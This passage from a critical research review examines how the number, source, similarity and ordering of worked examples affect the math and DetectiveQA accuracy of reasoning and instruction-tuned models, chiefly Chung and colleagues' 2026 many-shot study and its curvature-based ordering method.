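| The answer is right but the program marked it wrong | The model did not follow the required format | Extract the answers again with a second method |

Format is the best thing to check first, because an answer that the scoring program can't find may look like any other mistake. On the math problems, Zhang and colleagues counted the responses in which the program could find a boxed answer. On HotpotQA, a test of general knowledge questions, they counted the responses that contained the correct answer but got no credit. They excluded replies in which the model said it couldn't decide, since such a reply can repeat the right words without answering.

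Cut-off replies are easy to count when the provider labels responses that reached their token limit, as Anthropic does. If many replies are cut off with examples in the prompt but few are without them, the first remedy is to raise the limit or remove an example, since changing the mathematics in the examples would not help.

When a model solves an example problem instead of the one asked, its response can look correct because the reasoning may be sound. Comparing its final answer with the examples' answers catches this error quickly, but some matches will be coincidental. Running the same questions without the examples shows how often the model's wrong answers match the examples' answers by chance.

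Copied steps take more judgement to evaluate. The number 18 in the digits problem came from the example but was also correct, so a search for shared text would have flagged a true statement. Such a search can find passages to check, but someone still has to check the argument.

When a model misses an example's method, its solution may not show that the example contributed to the mistake. In the chair problem, a reader who saw only the solution would think the model had simply misread the rules. The only way to link such a mistake to the example is to run the question several times with and without the example and check whether the mistake is rarer without it.

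## Reasoning models given up to 128 examples (2026)

Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that one to three long traces lowered the accuracy of every reasoning model they tested. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chung and colleagues gave models up to 128 worked examples. The reasoning models generally did better with more examples, which seems to contradict the 2025 result.

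### The models, tests and examples

Four of the eight main models were instruction-tuned: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. The other four were reasoning models: Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, QwQ-32B from the same developer, and DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion weights. The tests on the order of the examples also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The math problems came from GSM8K and from the geometry, number theory, and counting and probability subjects in MATH. Another test, DetectiveQA, asks multiple-choice questions about detective novels. Each question comes with evidence from the story, and the dataset includes written reasoning that leads from the evidence to the answer. Chung and colleagues removed test questions about novels that also appeared in the training set. Their scores correspond to 479 geometry problems, 540 number theory problems and 154 detective questions, so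 one percentage point is about five problems in either of those MATH subjects and one or two questions in DetectiveQA.

The worked examples and their solutions came from each dataset's training portion. The prompt for MATH also included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and it ended with "Let's think step by step". The researchers stopped at 128 examples because a geometry example could be about 30 times as long as one from a test of sorting customers' messages to a bank. The Qwen models' window held about 131,000 tokens, so 128 examples could average at most about 1,000 tokens each, whereas R1's traces with their answers had averaged nearly 7,000.

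### Reasoning models gained, but unevenly

Llama 3.3 70B became less accurate on the math tests as Chung and colleagues added examples, while QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate. Qwen3 8B also improved, with about a ninth of Llama's weights, so size does not explain the difference. The instruction-tuned models could use long prompts, since they improved steadily on classification tasks.

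The next table shows the scores of Qwen3 14B and GPT-5.2 with the examples in their original order.

| Model and test | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.18% | 65.76% | 65.14% | 73.07% |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.67% | 87.96% | 86.30% | 90.93% |
| Qwen3 14B, DetectiveQA | 75.97% | 74.03% | 70.78% | 72.73% |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 75.99% | 74.74% | 75.37% | 75.78% |
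| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.63% | 91.11% | 88.56% | 91.48% |
| GPT-5.2, DetectiveQA | 80.52% | 82.47% | 83.77% | 85.71% |

On geometry, Qwen3 14B solved 33 more problems with 128 examples than with 16, a gain that chance would not easily explain. It solved five fewer with 64 examples than with 16, so the whole gain came between 64 and 128. GPT-5.2's geometry scores differed by at most six problems. On DetectiveQA, GPT-5.2 answered eight more questions correctly and Qwen3 14B answered five fewer, but either change could be due to chance on a test of this size.

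Testing the examples in only one order can show a misleading trend. In an appendix, Chung and colleagues drew a new set of examples and averaged the scores over five random orders. Qwen3 14B's average on number theory rose steadily, from 86.33% with 16 examples to 88.07%, 88.85% and 91.19% as more were added. This steady rise is better evidence of a real gain than the geometry scores. Qwen3 8B's average rose from 83.48% to 88.04% with 64 examples, then fell to 86.93% with 128.

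The appendix also contains an exception to the flat or falling pattern that the researchers describe for instruction-tuned models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.55% on geometry with 16 examples and 32.78% with 90, although its scores varied widely with the order of the examples. Qwen2.5 14B was much closer to the pattern, going from 58.37% to 57.41%.

### Switching off the thinking

Chung and colleagues attribute the split to the reasoning that the newer models write before they answer. Qwen3 can run with this reasoning turned off, so they ran both sizes with and without it, using the same 128 examples.

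| Model and test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 73.07% | 65.76% |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 91.30% | 88.15% |
| Qwen3 14B, DetectiveQA | 72.73% | 72.73% |
| Qwen3 8B, geometry | 67.01% | 62.63% |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 84.63% | 79.81% |
| Qwen3 8B, DetectiveQA | 69.48% | 66.88% |

Thinking raised all four math scores, but it probably would have done so without any examples, because reasoning models are trained to solve problems this way. Showing that thinking lets a model make use of more examples would require comparing the gain from 16 to 128 examples with thinking on and off, but the researchers report scores with thinking off only at 128. That comparison would also have helped separate the effect of thinking from the effect of training, since Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in both.

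On geometry, Qwen3 14B wrote 24% fewer thinking tokens with 128 examples than with 16, and it was more accurate. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model had absorbed methods from the examples and needed less work to find its own.

But a long prompt can shorten a model's thinking for other reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared short and long inputs on MATH-500 with Qwen3.5 27B, a later model from the same family. With the long input, the model's average thinking fell 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. With thinking off, its replies were only 19% shorter. Short solutions in the prompt may also encourage short reasoning, as Yandex's researchers suspected when they left examples out of their harder tests. The 24% drop is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned anything, though the rise in accuracy still needs an explanation.

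### One solution for every problem

A better test of what the models learned from the examples kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first example, so in a prompt with 128 examples, 127 had a solution to a different problem. If a model mainly used the examples to learn what the questions and answers look like, the swap should have made little difference.

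| Model and solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, matching | 57.62% | 67.01% | 45 |
| Qwen3 8B, all the same | 57.62% | 65.76% | 39 |
| Qwen3 14B, matching | 66.17% | 73.07% | 33 |
| Qwen3 14B, all the same | 67.01% | 70.56% | 17 |

The replacement did not visibly lower scores with 16 examples, but with 128 it lowered the smaller model's score by 1.25 points and the larger model's by 2.51. Chung and colleagues call these clear drops and conclude that the models process the steps of the individual solutions.

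The drops are six and twelve problems out of 479, and both could be chance. In the last column, where nearly every solution was wrong for its question, Qwen3 8B still kept 39 of its 45 extra problems, and Qwen3 14B kept about half of its gain. Most of the smaller model's benefit from going from 16 to 128 examples therefore did not depend on solutions that fit their problems.

The direction of the result fits the Bayesian account, in which invalid steps should do more harm as the number of examples grows. There could also be a simpler explanation, that repeating one solution 128 times in the prompt distracts the model. A control with 128 different but mismatched solutions would have avoided the repetition.

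### How the program marked the answers

Something other than the solutions must have helped the models. One possibility is the form of the final answers, which were kept when the solutions were replaced. The marking program extracted the final number or expression, normalised it and required an exact match with the reference, so a model can lose points by giving a decimal where the dataset has a fraction. Each extra example gives the model another instance of the form used in the dataset.

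Marking seems to have affected the scores. GPT-5.2 scored only about 75% on the geometry problems, which come from high-school competitions, while GPT-5.4, a slightly later model, solved nearly every problem on the much harder AIME. Some of the GPT-5.2 answers marked wrong were probably correct but in an unexpected form, or perhaps came from replies that stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues used a second method to extract Gemma's answers, but Chung and colleagues did not report doing so for their own results.

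### Similar questions, different methods

If more examples help because one of them is likely to resemble the new question, choosing the most similar ones should help even more. To test this, Chung and colleagues ranked the training questions by how close they were in meaning to each test question. They put the most similar examples in one prompt and the least similar in another, and averaged the results over five models, three instruction-tuned and two reasoning.

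Similar examples clearly beat dissimilar ones on the bank's customer messages, but for both types of model they did worse than the alternatives on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA.

The researchers attribute the result to questions that look alike but need different methods. In one of their test problems, a triangle has a right angle at X, with sides XY = 60 and XZ = 80. A line from X meets the longest side, YZ, at a right angle at W, and the task is to find WZ. YZ is 100 by the Pythagorean theorem. Triangles XZW and YZX have the same shape, so WZ/80 = 80/100 and WZ = 64.

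The retrieved example also asks for a length in a diagram of right-angled triangles. But all its triangles have a 60° angle, so the solution halves the longest side, 24, to get 12, then halves that to get 6. A model that copied the halving would answer 40 for the test problem. According to Chung and colleagues, models given this example tend to reuse its steps and answer incorrectly.

This resembles the copying that Wang and colleagues found with R1's traces. It is also compatible with the success of retrieval on MathQA and of the rewritten problems that Zhang and colleagues used as examples. Similar wording helps only as far as it predicts a similar method, which it usually did in both of those cases.

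The order of the examples weakens the comparison a little. The prompts with similar examples put the most similar one first, furthest from the new question. The same paper argues that order matters a great deal in long prompts, so the reverse order might have given a different result.

### A model's own solutions

Chung and colleagues also replaced the dataset's solutions with ones that models had written. They had each model attempt every training problem ten times, then built sets of its correct solutions, its wrong ones, or its first attempts. Qwen3 made too few mistakes to fill a set of wrong solutions, so they used its first attempts instead, right or wrong. For some weaker models, they also tried solutions by a stronger model.

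The table gives averages over five random orders. The largest prompts had 128 examples for Qwen3 and 90 for the other two models.

| Model and test | Source of the solutions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 or 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | Dataset | 86.33% | 88.07% | 88.85% | 91.19% |
| | Own first attempts | 89.33% | 92.19% | 93.30% | 94.44% |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | Dataset | 83.48% | 85.19% | 88.04% | 86.93% |
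| | Own first attempts | 83.63% | 87.41% | 91.08% | 88.52% |
| | Qwen3 14B | 86.26% | 89.55% | 88.19% | 81.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Dataset | 23.55% | 22.21% | 25.97% | 32.78% |
| | Own wrong solutions | 35.57% | 35.91% | 35.61% | 36.12% |
| | A stronger model | 33.53% | 34.28% | 35.61% | 33.48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | Dataset | 58.37% | 59.00% | 57.70% | 57.41% |
| | Own wrong solutions | 61.05% | 59.67% | 60.75% | 59.46% |

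Models scored higher with their own solutions as examples than with the dataset's, in every row and at every length, even when their own solutions ended in the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with 16 of its own wrong solutions than with 90 correct ones from the dataset. An earlier abstract of the work, *On the Role of Chain of Thoughts in the Long In-Context Learning*, concludes that how well the examples agree with the model's own way of reasoning matters more than their quality.

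Chung and colleagues explain this with an idea from education, that pupils learn best from material just beyond what they can already do alone. A model should likewise gain most from steps that it can easily follow, such as its own. A simpler explanation for Llama is that textbook-style solutions may pull the model away from the style in which it works best, while its own solutions do not. Sixteen of its own solutions were enough, and going to 90 added only half a point. On Qwen3 14B, by contrast, accuracy rose by five points between 16 and 128 of its own solutions. The advantage of a model's own solutions also suggests that teaching the form of the answer doesn't fully explain why examples help, because the dataset's examples should teach the dataset's form best.

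The advantage of a model's own solutions over a stronger model's is less consistent than the paper suggests. With 16 or 32 examples, Qwen3 8B did better with solutions by Qwen3 14B than with its own. Its own did better at 64, and by 128 the 14B model's solutions were hurting its accuracy. Its score with them fell by 8.4 points between 32 and 128 examples, the largest loss in the table. So more examples can lower a reasoning model's accuracy even on a test where it usually gains, depending on which model wrote the solutions.

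The wrong solutions can only come from problems that the model sometimes fails, so the sets built from them may contain harder questions as well as different steps.

### Does order matter more in longer prompts?

Earlier researchers had found that the order of the examples matters less in classification as their number grows. Chung and colleagues shuffled the same examples into five random orders and measured the standard deviation of the scores. It stayed low on classification, but on the reasoning tests it rose with the number of examples.

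They compare a prompt to a course of lessons. What the model learns from each example depends on the examples before it, so changing the order changes what it learns. A longer sequence in random order also has more abrupt changes of subject.

That argument is incomplete, because a longer sequence also has more smooth transitions. Nearly every random order of 128 examples contains many abrupt changes, which might lower all the scores without making them differ more from one order to another. The appendix does not settle the question either. Here are its standard deviations, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest prompts.

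| Model and test | Dataset's solutions | Own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.86 → 0.76 | 1.28 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.81 → 1.42 | 0.79 → 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.58 → 6.29 | 0.72 → 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.83 → 1.58 | 1.19 → 0.70 |

The spread grew on three of the four models with the dataset's solutions and shrank on three of the four with the models' own solutions. Five orders are too few to measure a spread precisely, and even a doubling can be chance. If the models chose their tokens with any randomness, the scores would also vary somewhat between runs of the same prompt. Llama's spread of several points with the dataset's solutions is the only one large enough to matter much in practice.

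### Measuring how sharply a prompt turns

To find better orders, Chung and colleagues measured how smooth each order is. They converted each example (question, steps and answer) into a list of numbers and treated it as a point in space. After reducing the number of dimensions, they followed the points in prompt order and measured how sharply the path turns at each one.

If **u** is the move that arrives at a point and **v** is the move that leaves it, the turn is

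θ = arccos( **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|) )

The product **u** · **v** is the sum of the products of the two moves' matching coordinates, and |**u**| is the length of **u**. The turn is 0° where the path goes straight and 180° where it doubles back. The curvature of an order is the sum of its turns.

Suppose example A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (2, 1). In the order A, B, C, the first move is (1, 0) and the second is (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, and their lengths are 1 and √2. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.707, which is a turn of 45°. Orders that don't put B in the middle are much less smooth.

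| Order | First move | Second move | Cosine | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.707 | 45° |
| B, A, C | (−1, 0) | (2, 1) | −0.894 | 153° |
| A, C, B | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | −0.949 | 162° |

Reversing the order doesn't change the turn, so C, B, A also scores 45°. The measure therefore gives an easy-to-hard course the same curvature as a hard-to-easy one. This fits poorly with the comparison to a textbook, which starts with the basics and builds up.

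Random orders of 128 examples tended to score lower when they had more curvature, with correlations of −0.545 on geometry, −0.468 on number theory and −0.628 on counting and probability. A correlation of about −0.55 means that curvature accounts for some 30% of the variation between orders. But these orders came from the shuffling test, which used only five for each set of examples. With five points, even a correlation of 0.8 can be chance, so the case for curvature depends on the experiments that changed the order deliberately.

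### Sorting the examples

Chung and colleagues call their sorting method Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, although it selects nothing and only puts a given set of examples in order. Checking every order is impossible, since 128 examples have more than 10²¹⁵. Minimising the turns alone would also allow a path that runs straight but leaps between distant subjects. The method therefore adds the distance between neighbouring examples to the curvature and looks for a path with a low total, much as a travelling salesman looks for a short route through many towns:

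1. It starts at one example and repeatedly moves to the cheapest one not yet visited.
2. It tries reversing stretches of the route, a technique called 2-opt, and keeps the changes that lower the total.
3. It cuts the resulting loop open to get a first and a last example.

This takes under a minute on an ordinary processor. The order does not depend on the new question, so a provider can cache the examples.

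The table shows how many points the method added to the scores with the original order.

| Model and test | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, geometry | +5.22 | +3.34 | +5.42 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | −0.63 | +2.51 | +3.75 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | −0.37 | +1.48 | +3.48 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | −1.11 | −0.11 | +1.48 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5.2, DetectiveQA | 0.00 | +0.65 | +1.29 | +2.60 |
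| Qwen3 14B, DetectiveQA | +0.65 | +1.29 | +2.60 | +2.59 |

The largest gain was 5.42 points, when GPT-5.2 rose from 75.37% to 80.79% on geometry with 64 examples. The average change across all 24 comparisons was a gain of about 1.6 points. Scores fell in five of them, and the largest gain on DetectiveQA was four more correct answers. The method barely improved Qwen3 14B's score on number theory.

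The best gain also depended on the embedding model, which turned the examples into vectors. With a different embedding model, bge-m3, GPT-5.2 scored 76.83% in the same test, a gain of only 1.46 percentage points. Its gains with 16 and 32 examples were less affected, at 4.38 and 3.55 percentage points.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that order matters. Chung and colleagues arranged the same examples in a second order, which still kept neighbours close together but favoured sharp turns. They compared the two orders on geometry and number theory with both models at all four lengths, and the smooth order scored higher in all sixteen comparisons. The widest gap was 7.72 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 16 examples.

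Averaged over the two models and two subjects, the smooth order's lead shrank as examples were added, from 4.1 points with 16 examples to 2.7 with 32, 2.4 with 64 and 1.8 with 128. The lead should have widened if order mattered more in longer prompts.

Sorting also made GPT-5.2's geometry score depend on the number of examples, which had made almost no difference in the original order. In the smooth order, the model did best with the shortest prompt, scoring 81.21% with 16 examples. With 128 examples, it scored 75.99%, solving 25 fewer problems.

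### Reconciling the gains with the harm

The findings of Chung and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues can both be true of the same model. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B. Its accuracy fell when the prompt included one to three long traces rather than no examples, and rose when the number of short solutions increased from 16 to 128.

Wang and colleagues measured every loss against a prompt without examples. Chung and colleagues report no score for a prompt without examples in any table, including those in the appendix, where the smallest prompts contain 16 examples. Their results therefore show that 128 examples can be better than 16, but not that either number is better than none. For Qwen3 14B on geometry, we can't tell from the four reported scores whether the examples helped or hurt.

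| If the score with no examples were | 16 to 64 examples (65–66%) | 128 examples (73%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Helped | Helped more |
| 70% | Hurt | Helped |
| 80% | Hurt | Hurt less |

Accuracy can rise as examples are added but remain lower than with no examples. This happened with Qwen2.5 7B when Pushkin and colleagues scored it by the hash-mark pattern. They also found that Mathstral 7B scored 86.1% on GSM8K with only the instruction to think step by step, compared with the 77.1% its developer had reported with worked examples. In their view, tests with worked examples no longer measure how well advanced models reason.

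The example traces from R1 were also far longer than the datasets' solutions. Total length is unlikely to be the main cause of the harm, though. At 300 tokens each, about the length of a nine-step solution, 128 examples would take up 38,400 tokens, nearly twice as many as three average traces. How the researchers chose the examples may matter more. Wang and colleagues retrieved the problems most similar to each question, a method that also did badly in the later study.

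Solutions in a model's own style can also do harm. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Ministral 3 8B did much worse with three of its own correct solutions than with no examples. Chung and colleagues had found that such solutions work better than the dataset's, but this does not imply that they work better than no examples.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 128-example experiment. The closest work from the second half of the year, by Pushkin and colleagues in August and Zhang and colleagues in November, includes prompts with no examples, but it uses at most 16 worked examples on GSM8K and mostly three on MATH-500. The most useful addition would be a small experiment running the Qwen3 models on the same geometry and number theory problems with the same instructions but no examples, then marking all the answers by a rule that accepts equivalent forms.
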